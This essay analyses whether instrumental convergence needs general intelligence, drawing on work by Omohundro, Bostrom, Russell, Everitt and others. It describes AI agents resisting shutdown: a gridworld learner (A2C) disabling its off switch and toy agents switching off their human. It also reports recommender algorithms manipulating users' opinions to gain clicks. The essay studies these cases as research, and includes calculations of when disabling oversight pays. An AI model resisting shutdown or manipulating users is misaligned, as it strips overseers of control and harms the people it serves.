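# How much cognitive breadth does instrumental convergence require?

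## The argument, and five kinds of breadth it might need

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. These means include staying in operation and gaining resources and influence. The claim is central to arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence because it offers a way to predict some of an AI system's behaviour without knowing its final goals. People usually state it about highly intelligent or "general" systems, but the best-known early example suggests that the argument may need very little of that generality.

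The computer scientist Steve Omohundro opened *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by asking whether a robot that plays chess could do any harm. He argued that it could, because unless its designers take special precautions, it will resist shutdown, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called these tendencies "drives", which he defined in the paper's 2007 abstract as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

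Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues roughly that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess once it is off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), published on Omohundro's own site, makes a similar case for acquiring resources, since a chess robot needs computers to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. The robot also has reason to improve itself, because a better learning algorithm helps in every later game.

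The argument doesn't mention general intelligence. In *AGI-08 Talk*, which accompanied the paper, Omohundro (2009) described an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, and said he did not care what the goal was or whether the system ran on neural networks or theorem provers. He did speak of "sufficiently powerful" systems, and at one point he asked for at least some ability to model the future effects of actions. But the chess robot in the paper's example breaks into computers, hires tutors and works around its owners' attempts to unplug it, and no chess program on sale does any of this. The robot is narrow in its goal and in hardly any other way, so the example doesn't show whether a system that is only good at chess would face the same pressures.

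Four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that having certain things would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised, for many goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. The argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent's goal extends some way into the future. If the agent still exists then, it can often help achieve the goal, which gives it a reason to preserve itself.

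Bostrom defines intelligence in this thesis as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". "In general" could mean means-ends reasoning as such, or means-ends reasoning about everything. A parenthesis in the same passage favours the first, weaker reading, since it allows that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. So generality is not part of the definition, though it enters through the examples, which are mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence whose instrumental reasoning far exceeds any human's. Bostrom's reason for this choice is that a more intelligent agent is more likely to *recognise* what would serve its goals. This leaves open whether a less intelligent agent would have the same reasons but fail to notice them.

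Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the most compact version of the argument. In his 2016 article for Scientific American, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a robot instructed only to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. Russell later reduced the case to a toy Markov decision process in an online exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of choice over time, made up of a set of states, actions that lead from state to state, and a reward for each state. In Russell's example, the only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A "human" in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best policy is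 to press the button. Russell's point was that the agent needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do this.

It requires no breadth of competence either, since the toy agent can do only two or three things in a world of a few states. But Russell built the human, the risk and the button into those states and actions by hand, and he stipulated that the agent finds the best policy. An engineer with a real coffee robot can't assume any of this.

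### Useful, rational to pursue, pursued

"Instrumental convergence" covers three claims, which may require different things of the agent. The first is that having a certain thing would help the agent reach its goal. The second is that *pursuing* that thing would be rational, once the agent has weighed the drawbacks and risks. The third is that the agent will in fact pursue it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what is useful from what is rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. He thinks Bostrom's formulation slides from the usefulness of resources or technology to the pursuit of them, and that the phrase "will be incentivised", applied to an AI, obscures the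 same slide. His complaint about the wording is fair, though Bostrom was more careful further on, granting that agents without easy means of acquiring resources may often find the investment not worth making.

A decision problem contains an instrumental incentive when the agent could better achieve its goal by changing some variable that its actions can affect. The incentive can exist without the agent noticing it, and another use of the agent's time can outweigh it.

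Russell's coffee problem shows how cost comes in. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and lies *n* steps away, and the human will switch the agent off on the way with probability *p*. Pressing the button removes the danger but uses up one step. Suppose also that the agent cares less about later rewards, as most such models assume. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which the model multiplies a reward for each step it lies in the future. Leaving the human alone is then worth (1 − *p*)γⁿ, and pressing the button first is worth γⁿ⁺¹. Pressing is better only if

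γ > 1 − *p*.

If the chance of shutdown is one in a hundred, an agent with γ = 0.999 should press the button and one with γ = 0.95 should not. Freedom from interruption is useful to both. Russell's "however small" holds when the agent doesn't discount, or when the button takes no time to press.

Gallow reports that some have answered him by saying that costs will be much lower for a superintelligence than for us. He replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires. This reply seems too quick, because the chance of failure is a large part of the cost of most undertakings, and greater competence lowers that chance for almost any set of desires. If that is right, competence could affect what is rational even where it doesn't affect what is useful.

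Whether an agent has reason to avoid being switched off can also depend on factors other than breadth. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off. Suppose the robot gives the action an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8 if the human reliably allows the good action and stops the bad one, because that removes the loss. The robot therefore does best to leave its off switch alone. If the robot is instead certain that the action is good, and the human sometimes errs, waiting only adds a chance of losing a good outcome, so the robot does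 better to bypass the human. The robot has the same range of skills in both cases, but how sure it is about its goal and how far it can rely on the human's judgement are different.

The remaining step is from what is rational for an agent to what it pursues. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into "Goal Realization", the claim that certain things would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised, and "Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad, a philosopher, with many of his goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Strictly, this example belongs with Gallow's, because the robbery isn't rational for Thorstad given everything he cares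 about. But an agent may also fail to pursue something that is rational for it. It may never represent the opportunity, or may represent it and fail to work out the plan. It may not pick actions by their consequences at all, and Thorstad notes that many arguments for Goal Pursuit simply assume that artificial agents are well modelled as optimising goals. Or its designers may have trained the behaviour out of it, which is the exception Omohundro built into his definition of a drive.

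Thorstad adds a stronger claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that agents would pursue these things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. An agent can have an incentive to keep one server running, and act on it, without any prospect of disempowering humanity.

### Five things "general" can mean

Someone who says that an AI must be general before instrumental convergence applies could mean any of at least five properties by "general". These often occur together in people, which may be why the arguments seldom separate them, but machines very often have some without the others.

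*Generality* proper is competence across many unlike tasks and domains, including unfamiliar ones. A machine translation model has some generality. It can handle a lease, a recipe and a love letter in dozens of languages, though all of its work is translation. It hardly plans, since it translates the passage it is given without aiming at any later effect. Some definitions of intelligence in this debate don't require generality. Russell, in lecture slides on the off-switch problem, counts machines as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and a system with a single objective in a single domain can do very well by that standard.

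*Fetch the Coffee*, a LessWrong post, compares a coffee machine that has hard-coded knowledge of its task with an agent whose built-in equipment is more abstract, such as folk physics and the capacity to acquire language. The post places the serious safety concern with the agent. That is plausible for real kitchens, where a robot has to cope with strange cupboards and people in the way, and this practical need is why generality keeps coming back into the argument. But a robot that needs breadth to get the coffee may not need any *further* breadth to have a reason to stay switched on.

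*Model scope* is the range of things an agent's world model represents. A world model is the agent's internal means of predicting what will follow from its actions. It may represent only a game board, or it may include the computer, its operators and the economy. A model can be large in one respect and still leave out much else. The forecasting programs that weather services run, for example, represent the atmosphere of the entire planet, but not the machines that run them, the staff who could stop them, or anything the programs might do about either. These programs are predictors, not agents, but model scope concerns only the part of an agent that predicts.

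One of the sharper objections to Omohundro is about model scope. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only relative to the search space its designers defined, so no amount of extra computing power would lead it outside that space. More computing power makes the search deeper but doesn't add an off switch to the things the program can consider.

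*Action scope* is the range of things in the world that an agent's outputs can change. A protective relay on a power line can black out a district, though it only compares a current with a threshold and has almost no model and no horizon. Some researchers hope for the opposite combination when they propose to seal a very capable machine behind a firewall and use it only to answer questions. Its model might cover most of science while its outputs reached only one screen. Russell doubts the plan because nobody has yet built a firewall that keeps out ordinary humans. If he is right, a system's actual action scope can be wider than its designers intend, and its incentives depend on the actual scope.

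*Goal scope* is how much of the world, and how much of the future, an agent's goal is about. Large goals are easy to write down. A programmer could define a score equal to the number of paperclips that will ever exist and attach it to a program whose only output turns a lamp on and off. It is less clear that the program would then *have* that goal. Bostrom allows that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, but adds that for an agent to have a set of motivations, those motivations may need to be functionally integrated with how it decides. A lamp controller that cannot predict the number of paperclips cannot use that number to decide what to do. Goal scope may therefore depend to some extent on model scope.

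A small goal also doesn't always mean small ambitions. Gallow imagines an agent whose only aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the milk. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is also modest but has no deadline. It wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there are 32, as long as doing so sacrifices nothing it values and it has nothing better to do.

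*Planning horizon*, finally, is how far into the future an agent considers consequences when it chooses. An ordinary chess engine is the textbook case of an agent with a long horizon but little other breadth, since it searches many moves deep over a model that contains only sixty-four squares and the rules. In formal models, the discount factor usually sets the horizon. A reward a hundred steps away keeps less than a thirty-thousandth of its value with γ = 0.9, but more than a third with γ = 0.99. A *myopic* agent considers only immediate or very near consequences, which corresponds to a γ at or close to 0. Horizon is distinct from goal scope, though both concern the future. An agent can have a goal about the next thousand years and discount so steeply that the goal makes almost no difference to what it does today. Bostrom concedes something similar in a footnote that lists a very high discount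 rate among the reasons a superintelligence might not bother to develop a technology.

The classic cases look very unlike one another on these measures.

| | Generality | Model scope | Action scope | Goal scope | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess engine | One game | Board and rules | Legal moves | The current game | Many moves |
| Omohundro's chess robot | Chess, computer intrusion, dealing with people | Its own switch, other machines, its owners | Computers, money, people | All the chess it could ever play | Its whole future |
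| Russell's toy coffee agent | One errand | Coffee, a human, a button | Fetching, pressing | One coffee | A few steps |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Very wide in the examples, though not by definition | The physical universe | Whatever its technology allows | Anything from a count of sand grains to every future paperclip | As far as the goal reaches |

Omohundro's robot and Bostrom's superintelligence have nearly every property in abundance, so neither can show which one instrumental convergence depends on. Joe Carlsmith's later argument about power-seeking AI also assumes several properties at once. Russell's toy agent has almost nothing in abundance, yet its best move is still to disable the human. Its model is tiny but includes the one danger and the one button that matter, which suggests that a model's contents may be more important than its size. However, Russell's result is about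 the best policy, as are the best-known power-seeking theorems, which prove that, under stated assumptions, most goals favour actions that keep more options open. These results don't establish whether any actual system finds such a policy and follows it.

So "does instrumental convergence require general intelligence?" is too coarse to answer and is better split into two questions. The first is which of the five kinds of breadth (generality, model scope, action scope, goal scope, planning horizon) must be large, and how large. The second is whether it must be large for staying on or gaining resources to be useful to the agent, for pursuing them to be rational, or only for the agent to actually pursue them.

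## Do narrow systems face these incentives?

Imagining what a narrow system would "want" is a hard way to tell whether it has an instrumental incentive. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers based mainly at DeepMind developed a more mechanical test. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) started from the idea that a goal and an environment together create secondary objectives, and worked out how to find these objectives in a diagram of the decision problem.

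A causal influence diagram consists of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. One variable is the agent's decision, another is the utility it maximises, and the rest describe the world. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent can observe that variable before it chooses.

Under the 2019 definition, an agent has an incentive to control a variable if it could get more utility by setting that variable however it liked. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticizes this definition for counting events the agent can't bring about. A farmer would earn more by controlling the rain, but that incentive doesn't predict anything the farmer will do.

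Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) therefore separate two properties in *Agent Incentives*. A variable has *value of control* if the agent could get more utility by setting it. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on the variable only if its decision can also influence the variable and that influence affects the agent's utility.

The exact definition relies on a hypothetical. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, and let *d* be some decision open to it. Imagine that the variable *X* takes the value it would have had under *d*, while the decision's other effects stay as they were. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy,

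E[*U* with *X* as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[*U*],

where E[*U*] is the expected utility. In other words, it would matter to the agent if it could choose *d* purely for its effect on *X*.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through *X*, to the utility. Without that path, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Even with it, the incentive may be absent or tiny, and they acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives. Applying the test requires knowing what causes what, but not how intelligent the agent is or how many kinds of task it can do.

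### A chess engine and its power supply

A chess engine's decision is its next move, and its utility is the result of the game. Its moves change material (which pieces each side has) and mobility (how freely those pieces can move). Both affect the result, so the engine has instrumental control incentives over both.

The power supply also affects the result, because an engine that loses power during a match will lose on time. Control over the supply would therefore be valuable. But no legal chess move changes the supply, so the engine's choice of move cannot affect the result that way.

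| Variable | Would control of it help to win? | Can a move change it? | Instrumental control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material and mobility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power supply | Yes | No | No |
| What spectators think of the opening | No | Yes | No |

Now suppose an engineer lets the engine spend a turn switching its computer to a backup battery instead of moving a piece. This adds both the missing arrow and the incentive. The engine's action scope has grown by one action, but it is no better at chess and has no new skill in any other domain.

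The engine can have an instrumental control incentive over its power supply even when it shouldn't switch to the battery. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning if the power stays on, and there is a 5% chance of a power cut, which would lose the game. Playing on normally gives it a 57% chance of winning (0.95 × 60%). Switching to the battery removes the risk of a power cut but uses up a turn, so the engine should switch if losing the turn lowers its chances only to 58%, but not if it lowers them to 55%. The incentive exists in both cases because the definition isolates the decision's effect on the power supply and leaves out the effect of losing a turn. The test therefore shows that a secure supply would be useful to the engine and that the engine could secure it, but not that doing so would be rational.

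The diagram for the ordinary engine is slightly idealised. A real engine's moves could affect its power supply, for example if its owner unplugged it after a humiliating loss. That path belongs in a complete diagram of the world, but not in a diagram of the problem the engine was trained to solve. The choice of training method therefore matters, because different methods can produce different diagrams, as Everitt's group pointed out in 2019.

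If an engine learns by playing against itself, a power cut during training would stop both players and the training process, and nobody would record a loss. This diagram has no arrow from the power supply to the utility or from the move to the power supply. To create an incentive, the engineers would have to add a battery action and also count power cuts as lost games.

### What AlphaZero learned to value

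In theory, the incentives over material and mobility apply to any chess player. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, is a useful test of whether a narrow system picks them up without help. It never saw a human game, and DeepMind rewarded it for the result, not for capturing or keeping pieces.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined AlphaZero's neural network at many points during a training run of a million steps. The network estimates how likely the current player is to win. The researchers fitted a simple formula that predicts this estimate from the differences between the two sides' counts of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The formula's weights show how much each piece contributes to the estimate. By 128,000 steps, the weights had settled close to the values that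 chess teachers give to beginners.

The researchers then repeated this with broader concepts from the conventional chess engine Stockfish. Material began to predict the network's estimate at about 16,000 steps, and mobility, king safety and threats followed from about 32,000. This order makes sense, since greater mobility is of little use to a player who doesn't yet know which pieces are worth keeping.

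McGrath and colleagues stress that their methods measure correlation, so the network might be tracking something that usually accompanies mobility rather than mobility itself. This is less of a concern for the piece values, because an independent method gives nearly the same numbers. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) estimates the values from the outcomes of AlphaZero's games, without looking inside the network. It values a knight at 3.05 pawns, a bishop at 3.33, a rook at 5.63 and a queen at 9.5.

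That study also estimated piece values for several altered versions of chess, and comparing them provides a small test of convergence. In one version, a player who stalemates the opponent wins instead of drawing. This changes the goal, yet the estimated piece values stay similar. In other versions, pawns can move in additional ways, which changes what the pieces can do but leaves the goal alone. The values are then quite different. So in this case, how useful a piece was depended more on the environment than on the goal.

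Having more pieces doesn't serve every goal on a chessboard. In losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all of them. Convergence requires a means to serve a wide range of goals, though not every goal, and two goals are far too few to establish that range. However, AlphaZero does establish that a system with no competence outside board games can learn to value a resource that nobody rewarded it for having.

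AlphaZero's actions affect only the board, so the resources available to it are pieces such as bishops, which aren't the kind anyone was worried about. To find out what happens when a narrow system can reach its own off switch, researchers had to build a system with that ability.

### An off switch in a grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of test environments, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells, in which the agent can only move left, right, up or down. In the off-switch environment, the agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal, and its route goes through a narrow corridor that contains an interruption cell. When the agent enters this cell, there is a 50% chance that it will be stuck there for the rest of the episode. If the agent first steps on a button elsewhere in the grid, the interruption cell no longer works.

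The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every step, up to 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same environment, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour by the button takes 12. The agent therefore scores 42 on the direct route if nothing interrupts it, and 38 on the detour.

An interrupted agent scores −100, so the direct route is worth

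0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

on average. The detour is worth 38 every time. An agent that maximises its score should therefore disable its off switch, and by a wide margin. The designers wanted it not to. They judged the agents by a second score, hidden from them, which counted only the episodes without an interruption. On that score the direct route is better by 4 points.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, using small neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Both algorithms were recent in 2017 but are now well behind the state of the art, so the experiment is useful for demonstrating a mechanism, not for measuring what AI systems do today. Researchers still use the grids. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to them with agents built on language models.

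A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow learned to take the direct route and accept the interruptions. Both had the same grid, the same four actions and the same rewards, so a difference in breadth can't explain why they behaved differently. The difference comes from how each algorithm learns from an interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), had predicted this kind of split a year earlier. They compared two simple learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of estimates, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, both move the estimate towards the reward *r* just received plus the discounted value of the next state *s*′. They differ in how they value that next state:

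- Q-learning uses *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the value of the *best* action available next.
- Sarsa uses *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the value of the action that the agent *actually takes* next.

Suppose a human interrupts the agent by replacing its next action with a useless one. Sarsa includes the useless action in its estimate, so states where interruptions happen get lower values, and the agent learns to avoid those states. Q-learning uses the best available action instead, so it values the state as if nobody would ever interrupt the agent again.

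Orseau and Armstrong give a small example in which an agent avoids interruption even though there is no button to disable. The agent has a discount factor of γ = 0.5. It can repeat a safe action with a reward of 0.9 each time, or take an action with a reward of 1 that leads to a state where a human may force it to make a move with no reward. Without interference, always choosing the higher-reward action would be worth 2 in total. If the human interferes at least half the time, it is worth at most 1.75, while the safe action is worth 1.8. An agent that takes the interruptions into account will choose the safe action and never enter the state where the human can interrupt it.

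Rainbow is a descendant of Q-learning, and in the grid it behaved as the theory predicted, but only because of which move it recorded. When the interruption cell traps the agent, the environment replaces its intended move (left) with a useless one (up, into a wall). Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow recorded the move it actually made. Rainbow then learned that moving up in that cell achieves nothing and that moving left works. If it had recorded the intended move, it would have learned that moving left often fails, and would have valued the direct route less.

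Rainbow's indifference to interruption also doesn't amount to a disposition to protect the off switch. If the button had been on the shortest path to the goal, Rainbow would presumably have stepped on it, because it had no reason to go around.

Orseau and Armstrong showed that a minor change makes Sarsa indifferent to interruption as well. They also proved a similar result for an idealised planner that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This planner is about as general as an agent can be, though nobody could build it because it would need infinite computing power. They offered the planner as a counterexample to the concern, which they attribute to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown.

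Taken with A2C, this result suggests that breadth is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to resist interruption. A2C had almost no breadth and disabled its off switch, while the idealised planner has nearly unlimited breadth and wouldn't try to stop anyone from interrupting it. But the planner behaves this way because Orseau and Armstrong treated interruptions as part of the agent rather than the world, so that it in effect plans for a future without them. Their proof shows that such a precaution is possible in theory, which doesn't contradict Omohundro's claim about what happens when designers take none. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning algorithm could easily have the same property, and mentioned policy search, the broad family that includes A2C, as one doubtful case.

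### Recommenders that change their users

The gridworld is artificial, and its designers put the button there to see whether an agent would use it. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles people see online, are a more realistic case. Their action scope is small in one sense, since they only choose items from a catalogue, but those items can change the people who see them.

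Everitt and colleagues use a recommender as one of their main examples. The algorithm chooses posts, which influence the user's opinions, which in turn influence what the user clicks on. If the designers reward clicks, the algorithm's decision affects its utility through the user's opinions, so there can be an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. For example, it might be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, in which case the algorithm could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up emotion. The user's *original* opinions also affect clicks, but there is no instrumental control incentive on them, because the algorithm chooses posts too late to change them.

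Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a simple algorithm would act on this incentive. They simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. The simulation had five kinds of user, such as a "strong left" user who began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others.

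Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in a rule for how users change. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes a user more partisan, and so more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. The researchers based the rule on studies of polarisation on social media, though they describe it as greatly simplified.

Provoking the user could get the recommender more clicks, as a rough calculation shows. If it offers the strong left user only left-wing articles, it gets 12 clicks on average (30 × 0.4). Suppose instead that ten right-wing articles are enough to push the user to the 75% maximum. The recommender then gets about 1 click from those ten and 15 from the remaining twenty, for a total of 16.

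An ordinary Q-learning algorithm found this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's type. It then switched mainly to right-wing articles, even though few of these users clicked on them, and later took advantage of the stronger partisanship this produced. It exploited every type of user except the centrist in a similar way.

This result bears on breadth because the algorithm had no explicit model of the users' opinions. Tracking their behaviour was enough for it to learn that certain sequences of articles led to more clicks. So an agent trained by trial and error can manipulate a variable that its designers never included in its model.

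In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) ran a related simulation with a different model of how preferences change. They compared a recommender that maximises long-term engagement with a myopic one that optimises only for the user's present tastes. Their baseline was how preferences would drift under random recommendations. The long-term recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point, and the myopic one pushed them in the same direction, but less far. On their measure of unwanted change, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one.

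The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences, but the shift didn't help it meet its own objective. The shift was a side effect rather than a means to an end, and Everitt and colleagues' definition excludes side effects. So a company that found its recommender was changing people's tastes would still have to find out whether the system was performing better *because of* the change.

Both simulations depend on assumptions about people. The researchers programmed the users to become more partisan in one and to change their tastes in the other. The experiments therefore show what a narrow learner will do if people respond in these ways, but not how much real recommenders manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. But the conditions for it were becoming more common. Both papers report that large platforms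 had begun to train their recommenders with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards and suits long-term objectives.

Designers can remove the incentive without making the system less capable. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the reward, because the predictions depend only on the original ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans see a practical problem. People develop new interests for reasons unrelated to the recommender, and a system that uses an old model of the user will keep serving the old interests. To update the model properly, the designers would have to separate the changes the system caused from those that would have happened anyway.

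In the researchers' diagrams, none of these recommenders has an incentive to protect its own servers. They compete for human attention. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) imagines a future in which thousands of narrow machine learning systems compete for people's attention and money and become very hard to remove. The scenario is speculation, and he calls it "implausibly specific". But in it, the same resource is useful to many systems with different objectives, and none of them has to be general to compete for it.

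### Is it instrumental if nobody planned it?

A2C learned to press the button without working out that this would help it reach the goal. During training it sometimes stepped on the button by chance, and those episodes went better than others, so the algorithm made the moves that led to the button more likely. The recommender learned to provoke its users in much the same way. A planner would instead use a model of the world to predict the outcomes of pressing the button and not pressing it, compare them, and choose accordingly.

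One could object that only the planner reasons instrumentally, so examples like A2C are irrelevant. On this view, Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about agents that understand what serves their goals, and a habit learned in training doesn't count as instrumental convergence, just as a reflex wouldn't.

The objection is right that A2C doesn't reason about off switches, and the gridworld isn't evidence that it does. But instrumental convergence is about useful means, however an agent comes to pursue them. A behaviour can exist because of what it achieves even if the agent never thought about that effect. For example, some moths dive when they hear a bat's sonar. The dive exists because it keeps moths alive, even though the moth hasn't considered the value of staying alive.

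Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between tampering that an algorithm could learn, because there is an incentive for it, and tampering that it actually exploits. To identify the second, they compare the policy the algorithm learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two policies recommend different things in some situation, the algorithm is exploiting its influence. The comparison doesn't depend on whether the algorithm plans.

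The same test works for the gridworld. If Leike and colleagues had removed the interruption cell and trained A2C again, the detour by the button would have lost the agent 4 points and gained it nothing, so it would presumably have stopped taking the detour. The behaviour therefore depends on how the button affects the agent's reward. This seems enough to call it instrumental, even if "reasoning" is too strong a word.

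The difference between planning and habit still matters for predicting what a system will do, because habits require experience. A2C trained for a million steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, so it attempted the same small problem at least ten thousand times, and each interruption ended only the episode. An agent that is switched off permanently can't learn from the shutdown. Trial and error can therefore teach a system to avoid shutdown only if its training includes interruptions that it survives, or if the designers pool the experience of many copies. A planner with an adequate model, however, might avoid shutdown without ever having experienced it.

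Habits also transfer badly. In another of the gridworlds, Leike and colleagues trained the agents to get past lava and then tested them on a changed layout. Both did terribly, averaging −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the entire episode. There is no reason to expect A2C's habit of pressing the button to be more flexible. If someone moved the button to another corner of the warehouse, A2C might well walk to where it used to be. A planner whose model included the new position would take it into account.

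A narrow system trained by trial and error can acquire a convergent behaviour in situations it has practised. Generality matters for producing the same behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which requires either much wider practice or some ability to plan.

Many systems combine planning and habit. AlphaZero plans during play by searching through possible continuations. Its training then adjusts the neural network to favour the moves that the search preferred, which turns the results of planning into something like habit. The network also seems to do a little planning itself. McGrath and colleagues could tell from its internal activity whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and they take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins.

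Training could also lead agents to value a means as an end. Turner's thesis describes a second scenario, in which developers train agents on a broad range of tasks and reward them only for completing the tasks. Staying alive and gaining resources help with most of these tasks, so the agents come to value them for their own sake. Such an agent would try to survive without having to work out that survival serves its other goals. Turner's agents are general and very capable, and the gridworld and recommender experiments don't show this happening. But A2C learned to press the button through the same first step, in which training reinforces a means because it leads to the end.

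## How far ahead must an agent plan?

Pressing the button in the gridworld took the agent four extra steps but avoided a much larger expected loss later in the same episode. Most of the means that Omohundro and Bostrom list work in a similar way. Money, better hardware and a backup power supply all take time to get and help only afterwards. An agent therefore has reason to pursue them only if it takes enough of the future into account for the benefit to outweigh the time spent getting them.

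How much is enough depends on the numbers. Suppose an agent makes one unit of something it values at every step. It can also stop for ten steps, making nothing, to build equipment that doubles its output from then on. If the agent counts what it makes over the next *H* steps and ignores everything later, carrying on as before is worth *H*, and building the equipment is worth 2(*H* − 10). Building pays only if

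2(*H* − 10) > *H*, which means *H* > 20.

If an agent looks 15 steps ahead, changing the equipment would reduce its output from 15 units to 10, so it should leave the equipment alone. For an agent that looks 100 steps ahead, the same change would raise output from 100 units to 180.

The result is similar for an agent that has an endless future but discounts it. Carrying on is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Building is worth 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), because the doubled output starts ten steps late. Building pays only if 2γ¹⁰ is more than 1, so γ has to exceed about 0.933. (The value of γ also matters in the formal proofs about power-seeking.)

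Now suppose the attempt succeeds only with probability *p*, and that failure ends all output, perhaps because the agent's owners notice and switch it off. With *H* = 100, building has an expected output of 180*p*, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above about 0.56, and this threshold is higher for agents with shorter horizons.

| Horizon (steps) | Output without building | Output if building succeeds | Chance of success needed |
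|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 10 | Building never pays |
| 25 | 25 | 30 | 83% |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| 100 | 100 | 180 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,980 | 51% |

The chance of success has to be more than 50%, however long the horizon. But this threshold depends on how much the agent loses if it fails. If a failed attempt only wastes the ten steps, an agent with a horizon of 100 steps should try if it has more than an 11% chance.

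The horizon also affects how much an agent should acquire. If the agent can keep doubling its output, each further doubling increases the total it produces as long as more than 20 steps remain. With 100 steps to go, the best plan is to build for the first 80 and produce for the last 20, which yields 5,120 units.

So the agent must look far enough ahead, give up little enough and have a high enough chance of success, and any of these conditions can hold without the others. The calculation doesn't include generality. A machine that can only make paperclips and build more paperclip machines could meet all three conditions, while a much more versatile system that looks 15 steps ahead would not. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, illustrates planning horizons with a dog. The dog runs when called to get a reward a little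 later, but it plausibly doesn't act for goals a few months away, as people do when they work hard now for a holiday next year. A dog can do far more kinds of things than the paperclip machine, but it has less reason to save up.

Generality could still help indirectly. An agent with many skills has more ways of getting resources, and some of these may be easier or safer than the ones a specialist knows.

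### The case against long-term planners

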